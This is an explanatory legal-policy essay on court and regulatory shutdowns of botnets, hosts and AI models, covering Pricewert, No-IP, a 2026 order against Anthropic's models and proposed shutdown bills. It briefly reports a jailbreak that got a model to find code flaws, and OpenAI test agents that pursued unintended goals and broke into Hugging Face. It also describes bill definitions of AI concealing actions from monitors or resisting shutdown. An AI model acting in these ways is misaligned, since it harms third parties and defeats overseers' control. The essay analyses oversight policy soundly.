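| Witness | Main evidence | What it helped to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Zadig, NASA | The chat logs, and 22 attacks on NASA from Pricewert's addresses | Pricewert's staff knew about the botnets and helped run them |
| A university researcher | Botnet software on Pricewert's servers, and a forum post welcoming illegal content | Pricewert recruited criminals |
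| A child protection centre | More than 500 cases in which analysts confirmed apparent child abuse material | The harm was serious and had lasted for years |
| The founder of Spamhaus | More than 70 abuse reports since 2005, and false promises in reply | Complaints did not work |
| The Shadowserver Foundation, a security group | 4,576 malicious programs controlled from Pricewert's servers | The botnet activity was extensive |
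| Symantec, a security company | More than 600 of Pricewert's addresses launching attacks within six months | The harm was continuing |
| An FTC investigator | Pricewert's aliases, and staff in Ukraine and Estonia | The different names belonged to one company, run from abroad |

The chat logs were the best evidence of what Pricewert knew, but the FTC had to show who was speaking. One speaker used a chat number that Pricewert's website listed for its head of programming. The identification of the other speaker was weaker because it relied on a forum user who described himself as Pricewert's senior project manager. The measurements of attacks did not depend on either identification, so misidentifying one speaker would not have defeated the case.

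The FTC applied ex parte, meaning without telling Pricewert. It argued that a warning would let the company hide money and destroy evidence while its customers moved to other hosts. It also asked for a ruling before 3 June, when criminal investigators planned to search the data centre, so that the search and the disconnection could happen together. The FTC's memorandum cites web pages that its staff visited on 29 May, and Judge Ronald Whyte issued the temporary restraining order on 2 June, so he had the finished application for at most four days.

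The data centres disconnected the servers. At a hearing on 15 June, nobody appeared for Pricewert, and Whyte issued a preliminary injunction that kept the servers offline.

### The customers the judge had not heard about

The FTC had told Judge Whyte that only Pricewert and its criminal customers benefited from Pricewert's activities. Soon after the shutdown, other customers wrote to the court that their lawful websites had gone down too. On 5 June, three days after the first order, Whyte told the FTC to propose a remedy. By the hearing, more than 20 customers had asked for their data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009). One business owner claimed to be losing thousands of dollars a day.

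On the thirteenth day Whyte appointed a receiver, an independent firm that takes charge of property for a court, to return the customers' data. Each customer had to certify that they had a right to the data, had no usable backup and knew of nothing harmful in it. They also had to pay the copying costs and produce evidence that the data was harmless. This put the burden of proof on customers whom the FTC had taken offline without having to prove anything against them.

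The receiver handled 59 claims, and all but three claimants got their data. Whyte acknowledged in a later order, *Federal Trade Commission v. Pricewert LLC et al* (2010), that the potentially lawful customers were "unknown to the court at the time" of the shutdown. The evidence against Pricewert was strong enough that he would probably have disconnected it even if he had known about them. But if the FTC had looked for lawful customers beforehand, he could have appointed the receiver on the first day.

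Customers found compensation harder to get than their data. Two of them tried to join the case and sue the FTC for seizing their property, but Whyte refused to let them. One then sued Pricewert separately for more than $350,000, and Pricewert did not respond. A private applicant normally has to post a bond, but the US government does not.

Whyte applied a stricter standard to the money than to the disconnection. The FTC asked for $2.16 million, roughly its estimate of everything Pricewert had earned from hosting over at least six years. He declined to award it without better evidence of how much was illegal profit or clearer notice to Pricewert. The final award was half that amount, $1.08 million, according to eWeek's *FTC Wins Court Victory Against Rogue ISP*.

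### What a judge must find

American takedowns rely mainly on three kinds of order.

| Order | What the judge must find | Does the target get a hearing first? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order without notice | Sworn facts clearly show immediate and irreparable injury before the target could be heard | No | 14 days, unless the judge extends it |
| Preliminary injunction | The applicant is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm, and both the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order | Yes | Usually until the case ends |
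| Search or seizure warrant | Probable cause to connect the property with a crime and to expect it in the place named | No | Normally 14 days to carry it out |

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the test for a restraining order. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing why the target should not be notified. Judges generally consider the four injunction factors at this stage as well.

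Those factors come from Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. Lower courts still disagree about whether "likely to win" means a chance above 50%. Some also let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weak one on another, as in Posner's formula.

The government often has an easier test to meet. In Pricewert, the FTC had to show that it would probably win and that the balance of interests favoured an order, but not that the harm was irreparable, because courts presume harm to the public. Another statute lets federal prosecutors seek an order against certain frauds to prevent "continuing and substantial injury". Microsoft, which has neither advantage, has relied on trademark and computer-fraud law, according to the Justice Department's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not Too Big to Investigate*, and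 on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders that support their other decisions.

To get a warrant, investigators must swear to the facts and describe precisely what they want to search or seize. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), probable cause does not require a claim to be more likely true than false. A judge can therefore let investigators seize a server on weaker proof than a plaintiff would need to win damages at trial.

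Until 2016, a judge could usually authorise searches only within the judge's own district. A large botnet could have infected computers in all 94 federal districts, and the Justice Department argued that coordinating 94 warrants was impossible. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge authorise investigators to search computers remotely across the country and seize or copy what they find. The rule applies only when the crime under investigation is unlawful damage to computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the damaged computers are in at least five districts.

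The change allows investigators to enter victims' computers. A judge must still find probable cause, so Scott Shackelford, a law professor quoted in SC Magazine's *Implications of feds disruption of Cyclops Blink examined*, overstated the power when he warned that the FBI could "hack into computers at will". But a single finding can cover thousands of people who are not suspects, and none of them can object beforehand.

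How far investigators must intrude depends on how the botnet works. Cyclops Blink, which prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, was run through a small set of control devices. The Justice Department disabled those without entering the thousands of devices they controlled. Kelihos had no such control devices because its infected computers passed instructions to one another. Investigators had to spread new routing information among the infected computers until those computers contacted only an FBI-controlled server.

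After a remote search, officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners of the searched computers. They have posted notices on the FBI's website and asked internet providers to contact infected customers. A judge can let officers delay notice, generally for up to 30 days, if early notice would help the botnet's operators escape or destroy evidence.

### From Waledac to the Dutch botnet

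| Case | Main evidence | Preparation | Time to the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricewert, 2009 | Seven sworn declarations | Not published; database searches continued into May 2009 | At most four days | Permanent ban and liquidation |
| Waledac, 2010 | Spam measurements and 277 control domains | Months | Same day | Communications still dead after six months |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Command servers and domains linked to a very large number of infected computers | Not published | Order and seizures on the same date | Signals down by almost nine-tenths in nine days |
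| PlugX, 2025 | A captured command address and a tested deletion command | About 11 months before the first warrant | Not published | Malware deleted from about 4,258 US computers |
| Dutch proxy botnet, 2026 | A researcher's report, then 200 identified servers | Not published | No court order announced | Host took the botnet offline |

Microsoft sued the unknown operators of the Waledac botnet on 22 February 2010 and got a restraining order the same day. Cranton, a Microsoft lawyer, reported that the company had counted about 651 million attempted spam connections to Hotmail accounts over 19 days in December 2009. The judge could decide quickly because Microsoft had already done its investigation. The company had spent months on it with Symantec, Shadowserver and the University of Washington, according to *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court* (Prince, 2010).

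The court kept the lawsuit and the order under seal, so the operators could not read about them before losing their domains. Security researchers also disrupted the direct connections between infected computers, which removing the domains would not have cut. In September, Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported no new infections since the action began. Microsoft was measuring its own success, and its estimates of the botnet's size vary. It first reported hundreds of thousands of infected computers, but slides in ICANN's *DNS Abuse* give only 70,000 to 90,000 as the number the operation cut off.

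In the Coreflood case, the US government used the botnet's own controls to stop it. On 12 April 2011, the government seized five command servers and replaced them with two of its own, the Justice Department (2011) told the court. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the new servers for instructions, they sent a command to stop the malware. The malware stayed on the computer and could start again after a restart, so the government asked for a 30-day injunction to keep sending the command.

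Requests from the Coreflood botnet fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April, according to Rashid (2011). Computers abroad make a rough comparison group because the government sent them no stop command. CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* reports that requests from abroad fell to about a quarter of their earlier level, while American requests fell to a tenth. Something other than the command must therefore have caused much of the decline. Removing the malware took longer because owners had to act on warnings from their internet providers. Lawfare notes that 100,000 infected machines remained.

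By 2025, investigators were willing to delete malware without asking each computer's owner. PlugX was spying software that the Justice Department attributed to hackers working for the Chinese government. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned network address that infected computers still contacted, and it later found that a command would make the malware delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it affected nothing else, then obtained nine warrants to use it between August 2024 and January 2025. It notified the owners through their internet providers.

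In the Dutch case, a researcher reported the botnet to the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, which told the police. Investigators found 200 control servers and at least 17 million infected devices. The police seized only some of the servers, for forensic examination, and the hosting company shut the network down itself once it had confirmation of criminal use, according to NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026). Authorities may not need a court order when a host acts on good evidence, but the Dutch authorities have not published the evidence they showed this host.

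### No-IP

The most serious known mistake of this kind came in 2014 and involved No-IP, a Nevada company that provides a fixed web address for a computer whose network address keeps changing. People use the service to reach home cameras and small servers, but criminals were also using it to control hijacked computers.

Microsoft applied for an ex parte order on 19 June and got it on 26 June. It had good evidence of the malware. It had detected two malware families 7.4 million times in a year, and found that they used No-IP in 93% of the cases where they relied on a dynamic DNS service. It also identified about 18,000 malicious addresses under No-IP's domains. It proved much less about No-IP itself, which it argued had done too little despite published warnings.

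On 30 June Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It planned to block the malicious addresses and let all other traffic through, but many lawful addresses stopped working. No-IP estimated that the outage affected about 4 million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers. Microsoft conceded only that a technical error had cut off "some" customers. It announced the next day that it had restored service, but No-IP disputed this.

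The judge had heard only Microsoft's side. No-IP said afterwards that Microsoft had never contacted it about the malicious addresses and that its abuse team would have disabled them at once. No-IP also had no chance to warn the judge that Microsoft's servers might fail under the traffic, which it later said caused the outage. Microsoft had returned the domains by 3 July. In a settlement on 9 July, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly taken part, and the two companies agreed to disable the malicious addresses, which Microsoft could have asked for in June.

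By No-IP's figures, fewer than one address in 200 was malicious. Taking down every address would have been worthwhile only if stopping each malicious one prevented more than 220 times the harm of cutting off each lawful one. Microsoft expected its filter to avoid that trade-off by keeping the lawful addresses working. Its evidence against the 18,000 addresses may have been excellent, but it had far too little evidence that the filter would work. The judge could have ordered a trial on one domain first.

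NetNut, owned by the publicly traded Israeli company Alarum, sold access to a proxy network that passed customers' internet traffic through other people's home devices. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), three security firms published evidence on 19 June 2026 linking NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, and the FBI announced on 2 July that it had seized hundreds of domains.

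In *#Op NutCracker*, the research group Qurium describes infecting its own Android devices and watching them join the network. This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two companies' servers, because it shows how a device gets into the network. Alarum dismissed the reports by Qurium and another firm as "flawed deductions rather than verified facts", according to Claims Journal's *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices* (2026). If the network consisted largely of hijacked devices, even customers with a lawful purpose were using them without permission, unlike No-IP's customers, who were using their own computers.

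### Regrowth after a takedown

Many botnets recover after a shutdown. In November 2008, internet providers cut off the hosting company McColo after a Washington Post reporter showed them what it was hosting. McColo was thought to be responsible for half the world's spam, and spam fell sharply. By the following June, spam had rebounded, according to the Associated Press (2009).

A botnet can also recover after its traffic is blocked if no one is arrested. In 2023 Lumen, a network company, blocked the command servers of AVRecon, a botnet of home and office routers. According to *International law enforcement shuts down major SocksEscort fraud proxy network* (2026), the operators eventually resumed normal work through 15 command servers. The authorities had to act against the network again in March 2026. Latrodectus, malware that police had already targeted, also resurfaced in the second half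 of 2025. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, repeats a saying in the field that takedowns without arrests merely produce smarter criminals. Waledac is a counterexample, since its operators lost control of it for at least six months although Microsoft had not identified them when it sued.

Operators can also buy replacement capacity. After Google disrupted IPIDEA, NetNut's largest competitor, in early 2026, IPIDEA kept selling access by buying it from other proxy companies. The FBI's action against NetNut had a much larger immediate effect. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* found that the number of home addresses visible on the network fell by 99.9% in about 60 hours. But 28% of the addresses remained reachable through another proxy network, so the shutdown left many of the devices available for hire. This does not prove that NetNut moved them, since one device can belong to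 several networks at once.

Arresting the person who runs a criminal hosting service can leave its infrastructure running. In late April 2026, a Russian who sold hosting to criminals under the name yalishanda disappeared from the market after a Moscow court put him under house arrest. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 of his customers' domains. In June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still used his known infrastructure. That is 80% of the active domains, the figure Intel 471 reports, but 52% of the original list. The arrest may have had little to do with the loss of the other domains, because criminals often abandon domains after a few weeks.

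Regrowth reduces L, the harm that a stop prevents. If a botnet does $10,000 of damage a day and its operator needs 30 days to rebuild it, a takedown prevents $300,000 of harm. It would prevent only $10,000 if the operator could rebuild in a day, and the case for accepting harm to innocent customers would be much weaker. Investigators can increase L by seizing servers, domains and backups together. The FBI at first missed NetNut's .io website, where the company was still advertising after its .com address had gone, but took control of it by the next morning.

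### Hosts that ignore complaints

A bulletproof host is a company that knowingly rents servers to criminals and protects them from complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes some of the methods. A host may demand excessive paperwork before acting on a request. It may also move customers to a new network number, a label that other networks use to route and block traffic. A host can get a new number in two to five business days.

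Spamhaus told the court that Pricewert would fake compliance by removing a website, waiting for Spamhaus to take the address off its blocklist, and then putting the website back. Between November 2008 and March 2009, Spamhaus reported 17 addresses with botnet command servers. Pricewert replied that the servers were gone, but Shadowserver's independent records showed at least five still running. Anyone relying on a host's assurance should likewise test from outside whether the harmful activity has stopped.

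Some hosts now advertise that they can resist takedowns. On 27 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized the website of Virtualine. According to the department, Virtualine had promised to move customers to another shell company and restart their servers after an official police request. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, notes that the advertisement proves only that Virtualine made the promise, since no public evidence shows that the plan worked. He adds that a customer who reappears elsewhere may have had backups and bought new hosting without Virtualine's help.

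When a host refuses to act, investigators can go to the companies that supply it, as they did with McColo and Pricewert. But CISA notes that bulletproof hosts lease servers from ordinary providers, so blocking a whole network can cut off people who have nothing to do with the crime. It recommends deciding in each case whether to block a single IP address, a range or an entire network, recording the reason, and giving people a quick way to challenge a block.

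Ordinary hosts can reduce the need for court orders and seizures by acting on complaints themselves. Arnold reports that the number of active botnet command servers fell by 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google in the second half of 2025, which suggests better handling of abuse. He expects much of the activity to move to less careful hosts. That would still help investigators, because a host with few lawful customers is easier to shut down without harming anyone else.

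### Applying the procedure to an AI agent

If the booking company asked a court to stop Fernhill's agent, the sworn evidence could closely resemble the evidence against Pricewert. An engineer would attach the booking system's logs and explain how they show the bursts of queries. The hosting provider could confirm that the address belonged to Fernhill's server at those times, and an independent expert could check that the two sets of records match. Swearing to the facts takes little extra time once the records exist, and it gives each witness a reason to separate what they measured from what they inferred.

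The order should then name the server, the booking systems and the traffic to block. An order to disconnect Fernhill, or every customer of its host, would repeat the mistakes of the Pricewert and No-IP cases. The order should also specify who can restore lawful service and require a hearing within days. Whyte responded to the first complaints within three days, but customers waited thirteen days for someone with the authority to return their data.

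The reasons for secrecy mostly do not apply to Fernhill. Waledac's operators would have moved their botnet if Microsoft had warned them, whereas a warning might lead Fernhill to switch its agent off. Under Rule 65, the booking company would have to show that it would suffer irreparable injury before Fernhill could be heard. It could probably do so if the next burst were minutes away, but not if the hearing could take place first. Fernhill would also dispute that the harm was irreparable, since it could later pay for lost bookings. The clinic manager would have a better argument, because money is a poor remedy for harassment.

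The 2016 change to Rule 41 would also help little. It covers computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation, whereas Fernhill's agent runs with permission on a server that Fernhill rents. Police could seek an ordinary warrant for that server, but they would need probable cause to connect it with a crime. If Fernhill merely gave the agent a careless goal, there may be no crime.

An email telling an AI agent to stop would be the equivalent of Coreflood's stop command. An order requiring the host to block the server's traffic is more predictable and easier for a judge to define. The FBI could test PlugX's deletion command in advance because the malware responded predictably, but an agent might obey the email, ignore it or do something else. The sender would also be using the same method as a hijacker.

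Botnets and AI agents differ most in the harm a wrongful shutdown can do. Disconnecting a botnet's command server does almost no harm if investigators have identified the right one, but an AI agent's server may also do legitimate work, such as answering support email from clinics. A judge who followed the botnet cases in disconnecting first would be applying a threshold suited to much less harmful mistakes. The full botnet procedure, with a sealed application and simultaneous seizures, suits an operator who built an agent to attack people, hides their identity and uses a host that protects them.

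## Shutdown orders from regulators

The booking company has to persuade a judge before a court will stop Fernhill's agent. A regulator that can issue its own orders may act first and defend the decision later. The US government did this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models. The government never published the standard of proof it applied.

### The order of 12 June 2026

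Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 went to fewer customers with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

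The order was based on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without writing a general rule or going to court. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an export, so the order could apply to people in Anthropic's own offices. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the statute that companies usually use to challenge agencies, so Anthropic could have argued little more than that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers.

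*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

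The letter contained no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. The concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and says other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

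Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* describes a more serious concern, that the jailbreak would also let Fable 5 write code to exploit the flaws. According to techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), the order reportedly followed conversations between Amazon and the White House about what researchers had got the model to do.

Anthropic accepted that somebody had probably found a narrow jailbreak but disputed whether it made anyone less safe. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak. If so, finding one does not show that a model is unusually dangerous. For example, if one new model in ten would really help attackers, and testers can find a narrow jailbreak in all ten, then finding one in a given model leaves the probability that it is the dangerous one at 10%.

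A more useful test is whether the jailbreak produces attacks that older models cannot. If dangerous models fail this test 80% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time, a failure raises a 10% probability that the model is dangerous to 47%. Anthropic says it made this comparison and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well. Anthropic had a product to protect, so its claim alone should not have decided the matter, but an outside laboratory could have repeated the comparison quickly.

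Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A limited order therefore caused a worldwide shutdown, much as Microsoft's filter cut off lawful No-IP customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order, and Mythos 5 returned to roughly 100 vetted American institutions.

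Maldonado notes that the two sides settled through private letters, which left no public record of what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. The available accounts conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, reportedly said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said it had never received an example that led to a harmful result.

Maldonado also argues that the limited release of Mythos 5 proves a narrower remedy was available from the start. But the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, which was restored to all users. Her other suggestion fits the evidence better. She says the government could have described the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, set a deadline for a fix and restricted only exploit-writing in the meantime.

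### What customers could not find out

Suppose Fernhill's agent had used Fable 5. Its requests to the model would have started failing on Friday evening, and clinics would have had no support email over the weekend, although nobody had accused Fernhill of anything. If the agent's software had switched automatically to another model, the email would have continued, but from a model Fernhill had never tested. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every tool that could call the two models, and to record when access ended and which model replaced them. Fernhill would need the same record if complaints about its agent began that weekend.

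The June order gave customers nothing to fix, whereas a customer suspended under a hosting contract can at least read the clause, correct the fault and appeal. Customers also could not tell whether the order would last two days or a year, so they had no good way to choose between waiting and rebuilding their systems around another vendor. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Maldonado expects buyers to split their work among several vendors and to hesitate before using the best American models for anything critical.

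The missing review date also affects how much proof the government should have had. Suppose the shutdown cost customers $50 million a day, and the jailbreak, if it was as dangerous as officials feared, would have caused $1 billion of harm that no other model made possible. A mistaken 19-day shutdown would cost $950 million, so officials should have been at least 49% sure that the jailbreak was that dangerous. If they had to correct mistakes within two days, a mistaken shutdown would cost $100 million and the threshold would fall to 9%.

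The threshold rises sharply if attackers can switch to another model. If the 19-day stop would prevent only $50 million of harm because attackers can switch, the threshold is 95%. Maldonado would therefore require the government to show, before it restricts an American model, that open-weight and foreign models lack the same capability. Officials should have to make this comparison, but they shouldn't always have to show that other models lack the capability, because attackers might need far more time or skill to produce the same attack with a rival model.

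### Four proposals for a shutdown power

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would write a shutdown power into law, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft, but none of these has become law.

| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what showing | Steps before the stop | Speed and review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Company complies as soon as practicable, and may petition the Secretary and an appeals court | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
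| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger for an emergency stop, unacceptable danger to block a release | Government evaluators test models before deployment | Emergency power almost at once after enactment; sponsors promise due process | Discussion draft, released 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Developer must obtain approval before release | Independent organisations evaluate the model | Model stays unreleased until approved | Introduced in the Senate |
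| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, D.C. | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Commerce Department petitions with its own detailed case | Judge decides without deferring to the department | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised revisions |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out its procedure most exactly. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. An incident is covered if the system interferes with a lawful shutdown, conceals its actions from a monitor, or escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Act also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage, which is the only kind of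 incident that requires harm.

The Secretary must "determine" that an incident has occurred before ordering a stop, but the bill sets no standard of proof for this. It does not allow an emergency order against an imminent incident. The Secretary must, however, consider requiring companies to build in milder measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk".

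Once the Secretary issues an order, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal, so a mistaken order could stand for a week before the company gets an answer. A company that ignores the order could pay up to $20 million a day. The company may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The company must also preserve the model and its operating records, which is good because they may include evidence that the order was a mistake.

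Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms of Anthropic's draft, which would make a shutdown much harder. The risk justifying a shutdown must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who find such a risk must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft also bars every other federal department and officer from suspending a model, so an order like the one in June would have to go through a judge.

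Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports two main objections to this procedure. The department must build a case separate from anything the evaluators found, which takes time. The judge must also consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public (C in the formula), but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft never mentions the harm of leaving the model running (L). This omission matters less than it seems because the department must already prove an enormous risk to get an order. That requirement and the delay are bigger obstacles.

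Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates said Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. The promise mainly concerned the wording that would override state laws, so the test for a shutdown may stay in the bill.

The MONITOR Act reverses the burden of proof by requiring a license, so a model stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the other proposals, it would keep running. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to binding safety standards. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release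 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger".

That phrase specifies how bad the danger must be and how soon it must come, but not how sure the Secretary must be that it exists. Anthropic's draft has the same gap. A model with a 1% chance of killing 60 people next week and a model with a 90% chance both pose a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths. A judge would have to decide whether both qualify.

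A revised version of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the Commerce Department block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

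### The summer's incidents under these bills

The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have justified an order under the Kill Switch Act. A jailbroken model does what its user asks, and nobody has reported that this one resisted a shutdown, hid from a monitor or caused $100 million of damage. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, it would also have fallen far short of the risk in Anthropic's draft.

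The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. OpenAI's agents pursued goals that nobody intended, which is a loss of control under the Kill Switch Act. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied even after the agents had broken into another company. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters almost certainly did not have it in mind. They could close the gap by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

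Under Anthropic's draft, the attack would have counted as an escape from the developer's controls, but the Commerce Department would still have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Politico noted that none of the summer's reported incidents appeared to have done that much harm. Requiring a licence to release a model would not have helped either, because the attack came from internal tests. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would have evaluators examine models before companies use them internally.

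### Article 79 of the EU AI Act

Article 79 of the EU AI Act divides the shutdown decision into stages, each requiring more proof than the last. A market surveillance authority, the national agency that checks products already on sale, must evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This first standard resembles reasonable suspicion, and meeting it only opens an investigation.

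If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the national market. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans.

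Under the EU's general rules on product checks, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. In an emergency, it may act first and hear from the company as soon as possible afterwards. In either case it must state its exact grounds, which the Commerce Department did not do in June.

The procedure suits a faulty product better than a runaway agent. Fernhill's agent, for example, would wake about 1,000 times in 15 working days. The authority must also find both a danger and a breach of the Act. Article 82 covers compliant systems that are still dangerous, but only those in the Act's high-risk categories, such as hiring and credit scoring.

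In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems. This would weaken Article 79 in the meantime, because an authority cannot find a breach of rules that do not yet apply. The Commission also proposed putting its AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The Commission has a separate power over models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It may require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a Europe-wide danger. It may also restrict or recall the model where necessary and appropriate.

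### Powers that reach one deployment

Most of these powers apply to a model or its developer. A regulator that recalled a model to stop Fernhill's agent would also cut off every other customer, and the agent could keep running on a different model. Maldonado points out that a recall does not work on an open-weight model people have already downloaded.

The Kill Switch Act is a partial exception. It requires vendors to be able to suspend a single account, and the Secretary could order a suspension after a covered incident. If a hostile email hijacked Fernhill's agent, the agent would be pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, which fits the bill's definition of a loss of control even if the harm is small. The vendor would have to notify Fernhill of the order as far as practicable. Only the vendor could appeal, and it might not do so for a customer who pays $300 a month.

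Article 79 can also apply to businesses that only use an AI system, because the Act's definition of "operator" includes them. The Act may not cover Fernhill's problem, though, because a sales agent for booking software is unlikely to be high-risk, and the ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm.

European data protection law is more useful here. An authority can order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. Such an order could stop Fernhill's agent, which needs clinic managers' names and addresses to write to them. Italy's data protection authority used this power against OpenAI at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. That was longer than the Fable 5 shutdown, but the authority published its reasons and then a list of conditions, so OpenAI's customers could read what had to change.

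Article 9 of the Digital Services Act governs official orders for hosts to act against illegal content. Each order must include reasons, a legal basis and enough information to locate the content. Like notices under Article 16, these orders are better suited to a threatening post than to a flood of queries. American agencies generally need a court order to disconnect a host's customer, and the FTC obtained one against Pricewert.

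### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A government can also sue after an incident. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state filed its case on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The suit came 18 weeks after the attack's last recorded action, so it could not have stopped the attack. But the court will have time to examine evidence that an emergency decision could not wait for. California may be able to make OpenAI disclose how many similar alerts were false. The usual standard in civil cases, more likely than not, is also much easier to apply to a past attack than to a predicted one.

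A large judgment might persuade other companies to pause earlier, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that led to it. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen this incentive by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability does little about the worst harms, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

### The case for acting on early evidence

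There may be no conclusive proof that a model can cause a catastrophe until it has caused one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will help somebody cause $200 billion of damage within ten days. If the regulator waits ten days for a ruling, as Parler did, the expected damage is $2 billion. Stopping the model for that long costs $500 million, at the earlier rate of $50 million a day. The regulator should therefore stop the model, as it should at any probability above about 0.25%.

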